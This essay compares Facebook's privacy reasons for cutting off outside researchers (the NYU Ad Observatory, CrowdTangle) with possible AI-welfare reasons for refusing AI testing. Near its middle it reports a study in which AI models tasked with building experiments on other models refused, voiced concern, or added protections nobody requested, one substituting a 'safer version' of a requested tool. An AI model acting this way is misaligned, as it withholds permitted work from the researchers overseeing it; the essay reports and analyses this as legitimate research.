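# Privacy claims against platform researchers as a precedent for welfare claims against AI testing

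## The comparison and the background it needs

Researcher access is the ability of people outside a company to collect or receive data about its product, or to test it. Academics and journalists rely on it to study social media platforms, and outside evaluators, who are independent of the developer, rely on it to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The company under study largely decides who gets access, and it sometimes gives an ethical reason for denying it. Facebook cited its users' privacy in August 2021, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. AI developers could cite a newer reason, the welfare of their own models. A welfare claim holds that an AI system may have interests of its own that some kinds of treatment, possibly including tests, would harm.

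Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that talk of AI welfare gives organisations new ways to resist accountability, and they propose that nobody accept AI welfare as a reason to refuse an audit. The history of privacy claims on social media platforms can help us judge how serious this risk is.

### The argument

The argument from platforms to AI developers runs as follows.

1. Platforms have cited a real ethical interest, user privacy, when ending outside scrutiny of themselves.
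2. In at least one case the reason did not hold up as the company stated it.
3. AI developers control access to their models much as platforms control access to their data, and they have a similar motive to restrict it.
4. A refusal to allow a test on welfare grounds therefore deserves suspicion until somebody has checked the reason.

Facebook's privacy reason for suspending researchers in 2021 did not hold up. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company wrote that it had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In that letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) called the suggestion that the order had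 required the suspensions "inaccurate". One case is weak support for a rule about a different industry, so the conclusion covers only who should produce evidence, and leaves open whether a developer that cites welfare is sincere.

The claim about motive is an inference for both industries. Some evidence suggests that the motive existed at Facebook. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), in *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021), relayed a New York Times report that some senior executives were unhappy with journalists for using CrowdTangle, a company-owned tool for tracking popular posts, in ways that embarrassed the company. For AI developers, the conference abstract of *Position* describes how an organisation could pass off discretionary choices about liability, publicity and risk posture as moral necessity. But nearly every company, including sincere ones, would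 rather avoid embarrassment, so this motive can justify checking a company's stated reason but cannot show that the reason was false.

### Pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the reason that moved the decision. The stated reason may still be true. People who accuse a company of pretext often run together three questions that call for different evidence:

- Is the interest real?
- Did it require the decision?
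- Did it move the decision?

What happens to users when their data leaks shows whether they have a privacy interest at stake. Judging whether that interest required a company to shut down a research project means reading the rule the company cites and asking whether a milder measure would have protected users equally well. Without internal documents or testimony, outsiders can seldom establish what motivated the people who made the decision.

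In his letter, Levine was definite that the order did not require the suspensions, but he made no finding about Facebook's motive. He only expressed hope that the company was not invoking privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

A company can also be sincere but wrong about what the law demands. Rebekah Tromble, a George Washington University researcher who had worked on data-sharing projects with both Facebook and Twitter, blamed "risk-averse corporate lawyers" for many of the limits on research data. In the passage CJR quoted, she wrote that these lawyers fear liability and do not see academic research as a threat. If her account is right, privacy did not require those limits, but it was not a pretext for them either. Conversely, a privacy reason can be true and sufficient to justify closing a tool, yet still be a pretext if executives close the tool because they dislike what people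 find with it.

### How outsiders study platforms and test models

Researchers get platform data mainly through application programming interfaces (APIs), scraping and data donation. An API lets outside software request data from a company or use its product. The company decides what the API returns and can restrict it at any time. Scraping is the automated collection of whatever a website or app displays. It doesn't require the company's cooperation, but Facebook's terms forbid unauthorised scraping, and researchers who must log in to scrape risk losing their accounts. In data donation, volunteers agree to share what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension. Citizen Browser, built by the data-journalism outlet The Markup, collected material from the Facebook feeds of people who chose to install it. A platform may still object even when volunteers consent, as Facebook did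 when it treated the New York University browser extension, which also relied on volunteers, as scraping.

Testing an AI model usually starts from an API as well. In the simplest setup, called black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. This is enough for much red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, but some questions need more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access from "gray-box" and "white-box" access to a model's internals, and from "outside-the-box" access to things such as training data, internal documentation, logs and custom retraining. White-box testing has been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in openly released models, but according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators had not piloted it on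 closed ones.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as being at the developer's discretion. It also lists practical problems that a platform researcher would recognise: very low rate limits, updates in the middle of an evaluation, and providers that substitute a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. Uninvited testers run a further risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats. The main exception is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with the hardware can test such a model with little need for the developer's consent.

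### How privacy became a reason to close access

The Cambridge Analytica affair gave the privacy reason much of its force, and it began with a researcher. Aleksandr Kogan ran a Facebook app that collected data from its users and from their friends, who had not used it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving developers the data of users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. The FTC alleged that Kogan's app took advantage of that extra year. The data trained an algorithm that scored people's personalities, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, matched the scores with US voter records for voter profiling and targeted advertising.

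In a later opinion on the firm, which had not contested the charges, the FTC estimated that the app had roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users and that they had 50 to 65 million friends, or about two hundred per user. Facebook's estimate was up to 87 million people.

Facebook's chief technology officer announced the response in April 2018. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, listed nine changes, several of which took effect at once:

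- Apps lost access to the guest lists of events and to the posts on event walls.
- Apps that read groups would need the approval of both Facebook and a group administrator, and could no longer obtain member lists.
- New access to the Pages API, through which any app had been able to read posts and comments on any Page, would need Facebook's approval.
- Facebook switched off the search for people by phone number or email address, because malicious actors had used it to scrape public profiles.

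On the last point, the company believed that most people on Facebook could have had their public profile scraped in this way, so the danger from automated collection existed before 2021. The Pages change is more awkward for researchers. Schroepfer wrote that Page information should go only to apps "providing useful services to our community", and Facebook would decide which services were useful. CJR attributes the severe limits on Facebook's APIs, and their effect on researchers, to the FTC settlement and European data-protection law. But Facebook announced these limits more than a year before the settlement, which complicates that explanation.

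The record leaves little doubt that users had a real privacy interest. The Justice Department alleged in 2019 that at least tens of millions of Americans had relied on deceptive privacy settings to keep information among friends, while outside developers could collect it through the apps those friends used. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but it is undisputed that an app could reach the data of its users' friends.

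### What the FTC order required

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) set Facebook's penalty at $5 billion. A judge entered it in April 2020, and four days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the new privacy terms in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). A 2012 order had already imposed much of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*, the earlier order required Facebook to get consent before sharing data beyond a user's privacy settings, to run a privacy programme and to have an outsider audit the programme every two years.

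Part II of the 2020 order covers consent for Facebook's sharing of "Nonpublic User Information" with outside parties. The term means profile information or user content that a privacy setting restricts. Before any sharing that "materially exceeds" those restrictions, Facebook must tell the user what it will share and with what kind of recipient, separately from any general privacy policy, and obtain the user's "affirmative express consent".

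The order limits what Facebook does with the data it holds. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor of computer science and law, said in 2021, in remarks that CJR reported, that the order therefore leaves users free to volunteer information about their own experience of the platform, including through a browser extension.

Part VII gives a company more reason for caution. It requires a "comprehensive privacy program", with yearly risk assessments and documented safeguards. Facebook must also make outside parties that get user data from it for their own consumer apps or websites certify every year that they comply with its platform terms. It must monitor these parties through measures such as manual reviews and automated scans, and enforce the terms against violators. The order lets Facebook base enforcement only on the severity, nature and impact of the violation, the violator's malicious conduct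 or history, and the applicable law, not on the public value of a project.

This rule probably does not cover a browser extension that reads a volunteer's own screen. Even if it does, Facebook writes the platform terms that the order requires it to enforce, and the order leaves it free to add an exception for research. This is consistent with Levine's later statement that the order "does not bar" exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

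The surrounding duties help explain why company lawyers might still be nervous. Part VIII requires an independent assessor to examine the programme every two years for twenty years, and the FTC stressed in a fact sheet that the assessor may not rely solely on what management says. Part IX gives Facebook thirty days to report any confirmed incident in which an outside party has misused the data of 500 or more users in violation of the platform terms. After a $5 billion penalty, the company had honest grounds for caution about outsiders who collect user data, and it could cite a government document to support that caution.

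### Why some people think AI systems might have welfare

AI welfare has no comparable document or scandal behind it, and it is disputed whether AI systems have welfare interests at all. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues at length for taking the possibility seriously, on the grounds that an AI system might be conscious or might have robust agency, meaning reflective and goal-directed behaviour that gives it interests beyond those its designers intended. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that language agents could have wellbeing without consciousness. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that their arguments fail and that welfare still requires sentience. Other sceptics hold that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic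 and its fellows programme, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) call the matter "uncertain and contested" and see no clear evidence that settles it.

Evidence is hard to get because developers shape whatever an observer might measure. Xiao and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems could have morally relevant inner states. They object that training can increase or reduce expressions of distress, and that nothing in the world forces anyone to correct a wrong welfare measure. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more hopeful about measurement, but they set moral status aside and study "functional welfare", meaning welfare-like states that affect what a model does. They tested Gemma 3 27B, a model with published weights, and found that it expressed more frustration and broke rules more often when they repeatedly rejected its answers. They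 call the results preliminary, and a model that behaves as if frustrated may have no interests that anyone could harm.

If models do have such interests, ordinary safety testing is an obvious possible source of harm, so a developer would not have to invent a connection between welfare and testing. Many standard evaluations work by deceiving the model about its situation, as Jhaveri and colleagues note. Earlier writers on AI welfare have listed confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as possible harms, and all four are standard tools of oversight.

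### Who refuses: a developer, a rule or the model

A welfare-based refusal means declining, limiting or stopping a test of an AI system on the grounds that the test may harm the system. The refusal can come from the developer, a general rule or the model, and where to find evidence of its motive depends on which of these it came from.

A developer refuses when its staff consider a particular request, such as one for white-box access or a long adversarial test, and turn it down. This comes closest to Facebook's action in 2021, because identifiable people make the decision and internal records might reveal their reasons. Those people may not be the ones responsible for welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* recommended that AI companies appoint an AI welfare officer without the power to set policy alone, so an officer's sincere concern would not show why the executives refused the request.

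A general rule can restrict evaluators without anyone singling them out. A developer could ban sustained abuse of a model in its usage policy, which sets the rules for using its product, and enforce the ban through warnings, limits or loss of access. The ban would apply to a red-teamer as well as to a user who torments a chatbot for amusement. The decision to examine is then how the company drafted the rule, specifically whether it considered research and whether it made an exception.

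The model itself can also refuse. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end some distressing conversations, which could include conversations with a tester. A model can also hinder research when it works as a research assistant. Cassel and colleagues asked five models to design and build experiments on other models, such as rigged tasks that the subject could not complete. The prompts never suggested that the experiment might raise a welfare problem, but some models voiced concern, refused, or added protections that nobody had requested. In the experiments with impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In one case, GPT-5.5 declined to build a tool for pushing models into "distress spirals" and reported that it had built a safer version. The researchers saw no covert sabotage.

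Claude expressed concern and took protective steps more often when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason. Cassel and colleagues do not claim that regard for the subject caused this behaviour, and they allow that Claude may just avoid anything that resembles harm. A model's own account of why it refused is therefore weak evidence of the cause. The developer's training choices are more informative, because the developer can make such refusals more or less common without itself turning down an evaluator.

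## Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, 2019 to 2021

### The earlier block on ad-transparency tools

Facebook blocked a predecessor of the New York University (NYU) browser extension two and a half years before it suspended the NYU researchers. In 2017 the investigative newsroom ProPublica started building a public database of political ads on Facebook. Volunteers installed its browser extension, the Political Ad Collector, which copied the text and picture of each ad they scrolled past. The extension also opened the menu in the ad's corner and copied Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing the ad. By January 2019 more than 16,000 volunteers had supplied over 100,000 political ads, according to ProPublica's *Facebook blocks ad transparency tools*.

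That month the extension could no longer collect Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular ads. Browsers record whether a click came from a mouse or from software, and Facebook had added code that ignored software clicks on the "Why am I seeing this" button. ProPublica found no such filter on actions that bots were known to abuse, such as liking a page or clicking through an ad. Facebook answered that it used other methods to stop bots from abusing those actions, and that the menu containing the button also let users hide or report an ad.

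The change also broke tools from Mozilla and the British group Who Targets Me. According to Privacy International's *Facebook political advertising rules block transparency NGOs*, 20,000 people had chosen to share their data with Who Targets Me. Engadget's *Facebook privacy safeguards limit political transparency* (2019) reported that the group's co-founder, Sam Jeffers, accused Facebook of "deliberately obfuscating" its code and of defeating the group's fixes within hours.

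Facebook gave privacy as its reason. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the change was a "routine update" against plugins that could expose people's information to bad actors. Rob Leathern, a product director, denied that Facebook wanted to stop publications from holding it accountable. ProPublica pointed out that the company had cited no evidence of any such problem with ProPublica's extension, according to the Georgetown Law Technology Review. Nieman Lab's *Facebook roadblocks ProPublica's ad transparency tool* (2019) quoted a better defence from Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, who tweeted that the press had demanded that Facebook stop outsiders from taking data and then complained when the rule applied to the press too.

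Stamos had a point, but "routine" was a poor description. In August 2018 Leathern had told ProPublica that its project served "an important purpose", but that Facebook would start enforcing its existing terms and would soon "transition" the newsroom away from its tool. Facebook therefore knew that enforcing its rules would affect a transparency project, even if it also hoped to stop other things.

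### What Ad Observer collected, and from whom

NYU then took over the Political Ad Collector extension and renamed it, according to NYU's *Ad Observer* listing in the Chrome store. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student in computer science, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor, ran it with colleagues in the group Cybersecurity for Democracy. The project had more than 6,000 volunteers by October 2020, according to The Verge's *Facebook wants the NYU Ad Observer to quit collecting data* (2020).

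The group also ran a similarly named website, the Ad Observatory, where reporters could follow political advertising in their own states. The site relied on data that Facebook supplied about political ads and added material from the extension.

A volunteer who installed Ad Observer in Chrome first saw a warning that it could read and change data on all Facebook and YouTube pages. The extension stayed inactive until the volunteer had also accepted its terms of use. From then on it copied the ads that appeared on the volunteer's screen. On its web page the Ad Observer team listed what it took:

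- the advertiser's name and the disclosure string, which is the line stating who paid
- the ad's text, image and link
- Facebook's information about how the advertiser had targeted the ad
- the time at which the volunteer saw it
- the language of the volunteer's browser

The team said it did not collect volunteers' names, Facebook ID numbers, birthdays, friend lists or records of how they interacted with ads.

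Volunteers could add their age group, gender and ethnicity. According to NYU's privacy policy for the extension, the software created an ID number, stored it on the volunteer's computer and sent it to NYU with the demographic details and each ad. NYU then added the ad and the details to a public database without the ID number. If a volunteer gave no details, NYU received only the ad data. Volunteers could view the ads that their own copy had collected, and could withdraw by uninstalling it. Ads already in the database stayed there because NYU had anonymised them.

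This design left a small risk for volunteers, because an ad that very few people saw might reveal something about a viewer whose age group, gender and ethnicity were recorded with it. But volunteers had agreed to share that information, and Facebook's main complaint in 2021 was about people who had not agreed.

In return, the public got information that Facebook's own archive left out. According to NYU's Firefox listing, such data had revealed, for example, that Donald Trump targeted some ads at fans of Audi cars and that some job ads were targeted to exclude women. Reporters also used the data. In April 2021 The Markup published an article on companies that showed different ads to users with different political leanings.

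### What the researchers found in Facebook's ad library

The team's largest studies used the Ad Library, not the extension. The library is a public archive in which Facebook promises to keep political ads for seven years. Facebook mostly relies on advertisers to declare that an ad is political and to name who paid for it. If Facebook discovers an undeclared political ad after users have seen it, it takes the ad down and archives it with an empty disclosure string, so researchers can count these ads.

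In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy used Facebook's API to collect 3.7 million ads that about 122,000 pages had created between May 2018 and June 2019. They found 357,099 ads with no named payer, and 54.6% of the pages with political ads in the library had never named one. Advertisers spent at least $37 million on the undisclosed ads, about 6% of the total. The researchers also compared ads for similarities to find advertisers who were secretly working together, and identified 16 clusters of probably inauthentic communities that had spent over $4 million.

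The NYU team's checks also helped Facebook. After the team reported missing ads, the company restored 46,210 that it had removed by mistake. The team sometimes criticized Facebook in public, but in NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*, it thanked the company for providing the only library with enough data to study properly. Google's library left out ads on political issues, and Twitter's listed only a few hundred advertisers.

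An empty disclosure string shows that Facebook eventually caught an ad, so the first study could not count the political ads that Facebook never noticed. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues tried to count those ads in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022). The API returned only ads that Facebook already knew to be political, but the library's web portal listed every active ad from a given page. From July 2020 to February 2021, the researchers scraped the portal, aiming to visit each page every 24 hours, and looked up each ad again 14 days after it first appeared. They gathered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had each run at least one political ad.

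They then measured how often Facebook wrongly treated ads as political and how often it missed political ads. Three of them read a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had taken down as political in the United States. They judged 55% not political and 22% political, and could not agree on the remaining 23%. To count missed ads, they looked at clearly political advertisers, such as candidates, because Facebook required them to declare every ad they ran. These advertisers had run 116,963 ads that they had not declared and Facebook had not detected, 61% more than the 72,678 ads Facebook had detected across all advertisers. Among clearly political advertisers, the rate of missed ads was up to 53 times higher in some countries than in the United States.

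These figures leave out the ads that Facebook stopped before publication. The company said it had turned away about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before election day because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. The ads Facebook caught after publication made up only 1.7% of the political ads in the study. The researchers also missed about a quarter of the political ads that they could later find through the API. Still, the audit uncovered errors that hurt advertisers as well as voters. Edelson told WXPR (2021) that Facebook had exempted government health bodies from its political-ad rules because it could not tell political messages about COVID from directions to a vaccination site.

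### From the warning letter to the FTC's reply

Facebook says the conflict over Ad Observer began in the summer of 2020. Clark (2021) wrote in the company's statement on the suspensions, *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, that Facebook had warned the team before launch that the extension would break its terms of service. Facebook sent the team a formal letter in October, two weeks before the presidential election. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy, Facebook demanded that they stop using the extension and take down their earlier results. It gave them 45 days, until 30 November, and said that it might change its code to stop the extension from working.

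The researchers refused. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* (2021) quotes Edelson as saying that the public had "a right to know how political ads are targeted". She told the Wall Street Journal that the team would stop only if Facebook published the information itself. Facebook had said that it would not ban the team until well after the election, and it let the deadline pass. According to Clark, the talks continued, and in early 2021 Facebook invited the researchers to use one of its own data sets.

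In March 2021 a reporter for the technology site Protocol told Edelson about a more serious accusation from Facebook, which claimed that Ad Observer had scraped data from users who had never consented and that the team had published it for anyone to download. Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs* (2021) reports that Edelson answered, "If this is true, this is my nightmare."

On 3 August, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and the project's lead engineer, along with the project's apps, Pages and access to the platform. The team lost access to Ad Library data. According to Edelson, more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting Facebook data through the team also lost access, and the cut affected a project measuring vaccine misinformation.

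Senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden and Amy Klobuchar criticised Facebook on 4 August, and Common Dreams (2021) reported that Wyden had asked the FTC to confirm that Facebook's excuse was "as bogus as it sounds". A Facebook spokesperson, Joe Osborne, conceded to Wired the same day that the FTC order had not forced the company to act. Levine sent his letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 5 August. On 6 August, dozens of academics and other researchers signed a letter asking Facebook to reverse its decision, according to the Daily Dot's *FTC blasts Facebook banning disinformation researchers*.

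The group kept publishing after the suspensions. That December, Edelson and her co-authors released their audit of Facebook's enforcement, using data they had collected before losing access. NYU's *Ad Observer* extension also remained available, but its Firefox store listing showed only 556 users about three years after its last update in November 2022.

### Facebook's case

Facebook's privacy objections were specific. Clark wrote that the researchers had "knowingly violated" its terms after a year of warnings. He said their extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and copied usernames, links to user profiles and targeting explanations, some of which were not public. He also said that it collected data about people who had neither installed it nor agreed to the collection, and that the team had put such data in a downloadable archive. He argued that this collection was unnecessary because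 Facebook had offered the team a safer and more comprehensive data set.

Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, linked the case to Cambridge Analytica. *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021) quotes a statement in which Stone wrote that research was no excuse for scraping user data "no matter the intent" and mentioned the $5 billion penalty Facebook had paid. The comparison was loose because the Cambridge Analytica app took its data through a channel that Facebook provided and collected data about users' friends without their knowledge.

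But Stone's argument for a strict rule doesn't depend on the comparison. An extension with permission to read every Facebook page can copy much more than ads, and its developers can change what it does in a later update. If Facebook made an exception for researchers, it would have to judge which ones deserved it, and it can't tell their intentions from their code. The last researcher to cause a scandal had also looked legitimate. The newsletter Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* judged that Facebook was right on the core issue but got the implementation and public relations "almost completely wrong".

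### Did the extension evade detection and scrape?

Clark did not explain how Ad Observer evaded detection, but the accusation is plausible. In 2019 Facebook had stopped the extension's predecessor from opening the targeting explanations, and by 2020 Ad Observer was collecting them again. Unless Facebook had dropped its block, the developers had presumably found a way around it. Facebook's security staff had reason to dislike that, because a malicious plugin might use the same method. But whether the evasion harmed anyone's privacy depends on what data the extension collected.

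Clark's complaint was about the extension, which Edelson denied was a scraper. She told Wired that scraping means writing a program that scrolls through a website by itself, whereas Ad Observer "rides along with the user" and records only the ads that Facebook shows that person. Her definition fits the team's audit of the Ad Library much better than the extension. Le Pochat and colleagues acknowledged that Facebook's terms might prohibit the scraping they did for that audit, but defended it as research in the public interest that took only publicly accessible data and did not affect users who were not advertisers.

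Facebook's terms prohibited anyone from collecting data "using automated means (without our prior permission)". Ad Observer copied ads automatically, so the wording supports Facebook's narrow claim that the tool broke the terms. But Facebook could have ended the violation by giving permission, which weakens its larger argument.

Critics also accused the company of enforcing its rule selectively. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC, asked why Facebook had not acted against other extensions that could reach the same information. Carroll suggested that a consistent policy would probably apply to password managers too. Uneven enforcement is weak evidence of motive, because it can have innocent causes such as too few staff, but it does suggest that Facebook didn't treat an extension's mere ability to read its pages as an intolerable risk.

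### Whose data was it?

The claim about people who had not consented was the most serious, because a volunteer can't consent on behalf of a friend. Protocol's reporting made it look much less serious. As Carroll relates, the users in question were advertisers, whose ads were public by definition and whose information Facebook kept in its own archive. Clark's post called them "Facebook users", which many readers would have taken to mean private individuals.

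Advertisers can have privacy interests too, since some are individuals. Le Pochat and colleagues note that the disclosure on a political ad may contain a person's legal name, but Facebook itself publishes that name when an individual pays for the ad. The extension also recorded how advertisers had targeted their ads, which Facebook did not publish, and it could preserve non-political ads, which disappear from the Ad Library when they stop running. Advertisers might well want to keep their targeting secret from competitors, but that is a commercial interest, and Facebook had told the public that it was protecting people's privacy.

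Facebook also made a privacy claim that did involve private individuals. Osborne told Wired that Ad Observer might expose the identities of friends who had liked or commented on an ad. Edelson agreed that this would be a privacy problem but said the extension read only what was inside the ad's frame, not the comments and reactions below it.

Her answer could be checked because the team had published the extension's code, and Mozilla had already examined it. Mozilla wrote in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that it had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it to users. Its staff read the code, tested whether the consent screens would help people understand what they were installing, and separately reviewed the design. They found that Ad Observer collected ads, targeting details and related metadata, but no personal posts or information about friends, and that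 it did not build user profiles on its servers. Mozilla concluded that Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water".

Mozilla was not neutral, since Facebook had blocked one of its tools in 2019 and Mozilla had campaigned for Ad Observer after the warning letter. A code review also covers only the version that the reviewers saw. But Mozilla made specific claims about code that anyone could read, and Facebook's engineers were well placed to find a mistake. Clark's post identified no private individual whose data the extension had taken, and neither he nor Osborne pointed to any code that would have taken it. The public evidence supports the accusation only as it applies to advertisers.

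### Was the other route to the data good enough?

Facebook did offer an alternative. In January 2021 it announced that researchers could apply for targeting data on ads from the 2020 election through a programme called Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT). Meta's *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021) promised the criteria that advertisers had selected, such as location and interests, for ads about social issues, elections or politics. A few thousand volunteers could not have seen all of those ads, and the people who install such a tool are unlikely to be typical Facebook users. Clark was probably right that FORT's data set was more comprehensive for the ads it covered.

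The problem with FORT was its coverage. Edelson told Wired that it included only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen. Facebook could defend the second limit, because details about a very small audience can reveal who was in it. But that limit also excluded the most narrowly targeted ads, which are especially useful for studying targeting. And because the data stopped at the election, reporters couldn't use it to see what advertisers were currently doing.

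A set of ads that Facebook had classified as political also couldn't show researchers which political ads Facebook had missed. The 2019 version of the extension had revealed such ads. In a single month, ProPublica noticed four groups running political ads that were absent from Facebook's archive, and Facebook cancelled the ads after ProPublica asked about them. FORT could have supplemented Ad Observer, but researchers who accepted it as a replacement would have had to trust Facebook's classification. The team had good reason to refuse to replace Ad Observer with FORT, though it might have learned something from using both.

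### The FTC order and the letter of 5 August

Clark carefully described the suspensions as "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", without claiming that the order required them. Many readers still took him to mean that it did. In the Wired article *Facebook's Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn't Hold Up*, Edelman (2021) observed that Facebook had made it seem as if it had no choice.

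Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne conceded to Wired, in an explanation that Gizmodo reprinted, that the FTC order had not forced Facebook to suspend the researchers' accounts. He said the project was prohibited by Facebook's privacy programme, which Part VII of the order requires. But the order lets users volunteer what they see, so the remaining obstacle was Facebook's own ban on automated collection, which Facebook could waive.

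Levine rejected the original impression, writing, "As the company has since acknowledged, this is inaccurate." He pointed out that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. He also complained that nobody had told the FTC that Facebook was about to invoke the order in public, even though the company's general counsel, Jennifer Newstead, had promised the bureau "timely, transparent communication" only a week earlier. Levine credited Facebook with correcting the record, but according to Gizmodo the company had not changed Clark's post or posted a clarification from the Twitter account that shared it.

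Levine's letter did not confirm that Facebook had used privacy as a pretext, though Seth Berlin, a lawyer for the researchers, announced that it did. Levine said nothing about Facebook's motive beyond hoping that privacy was not "a pretext to advance other aims", and he wrote that it was "not our role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties". He also did not assess whether the extension protected people's data.

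### Timing and choice of penalty

The researchers' supporters saw signs of a hidden motive in the timing. According to the Knight Institute, Facebook disabled the accounts hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying the spread of disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The timing is suspicious because Facebook had let eight months pass since its own deadline. But it had also objected to the browser extension for a year and had threatened further action long before it heard about this study. The new project may have prompted the suspensions, or it may just have come up in the last days of a failing negotiation. *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that the company also weighed the effect of research on its reputation and finances. This is an informed opinion, since the author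 had discussed such cases with Facebook staff for years, but it fits either explanation of the timing.

The penalty is harder to reconcile with Facebook's stated reason. Ad Observer ran in volunteers' browsers and did not need the researchers' accounts, so it kept collecting ads after the accounts were gone. The penalty instead stopped the Ad Observatory's analysis of political-ad data that Facebook had chosen to release. Facebook had interfered directly with an extension in 2019 and raised the possibility again in its dispute with NYU, but Edelson said it did not do so in August 2021. The company could reply that losing an account is a normal penalty for repeatedly breaking its terms, and that it deters others. But Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "to stop unauthorized scraping", and did not explain how a penalty that left the extension running would do that.

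## CrowdTangle and its replacement, 2020 to 2024

In August 2024 Meta, formerly Facebook, closed CrowdTangle, a research tool with far more users than Ad Observer ever had. CrowdTangle let outsiders see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting attention. Its closure is a weaker example of a privacy claim than NYU's Ad Observatory. In both cases the company took away a way of studying its platform and talked about privacy, but this time it mentioned privacy as a standard that the replacement, the Meta Content Library, would meet, not as its reason for closing CrowdTangle.

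### What CrowdTangle showed

CrowdTangle's founders, Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur, first tried to build tools for online activists, according to Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future*. They had more success with a dashboard that ranked posts on Facebook pages by engagement (reactions, comments and shares). Publishers used it to learn what worked on Facebook and to copy their competitors. Facebook bought the company in November 2016 and offered the tool for free.

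The CrowdTangle dashboard covered only public content. It updated almost in real time and showed engagement in 15-minute steps, so a user could tell how quickly a post was spreading. It counted comments but did not show their text, and it showed how many people had seen a post only if the post was a video.

Researchers and journalists soon used CrowdTangle to study the platform itself. Kerr (2024) reports in *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* that they tracked Russian influence operations, accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory and false claims about COVID, among other things. Facebook encouraged some of this work. During the 2020 election, it gave election boards in every US state access to help them spot misinformation and voter suppression, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. The Oversight Board, which reviews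 Meta's content decisions, often turned to CrowdTangle when Meta would not give it the data it had requested.

### The dispute over engagement and reach

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, set up a Twitter account that used CrowdTangle data to show which links from US Facebook pages got the most engagement each day. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly topped the list. The lists undercut the conservative complaint that Facebook suppressed the right, but they also made the platform look very partisan, and advertisers and policymakers called the company to ask about them.

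Facebook's executives answered that engagement is not the same as reach, the number of people who see a post. An angry political post may collect thousands of comments from a small audience, while millions of people scroll past a news story without reacting or commenting. Measured by reach, the executives said, the most popular news on Facebook was much more centrist.

The distinction is sound, but outsiders couldn't check the claim because only Facebook's own staff could see the reach data, as Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* pointed out. Nieman Lab had tried a rough check using the feeds of 173 people, a sample too small to settle the question. Its list of the most-seen publishers fell between Facebook's and Roose's, with mainstream publishers at the top but some partisan ones also included.

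Facebook executives checked whether Roose's lists were accurate and found that they were. Some then proposed adding reach data to CrowdTangle, hoping reporters would cite it instead. Silverman, who still ran the tool, replied by email, "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view." He said his team had already tested such a feature and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of those lists too.

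The email shows that people at Facebook considered the likely headlines when they discussed what data to release. Outsiders rarely see such evidence. But it contains nothing about CrowdTangle's closure, which Meta announced more than three years after the 2020 election.

Roose (2021) reported in *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* that Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call in April 2021 that Facebook was breaking up their team. CrowdTangle moved into the division that deals with misinformation and hate speech, some of its staff went to other jobs, and Silverman lost day-to-day control. Roose attributed the break-up to a yearlong fight between executives who wanted to be as open as possible about what did well on Facebook and others who preferred to publish selected figures in the company's own reports.

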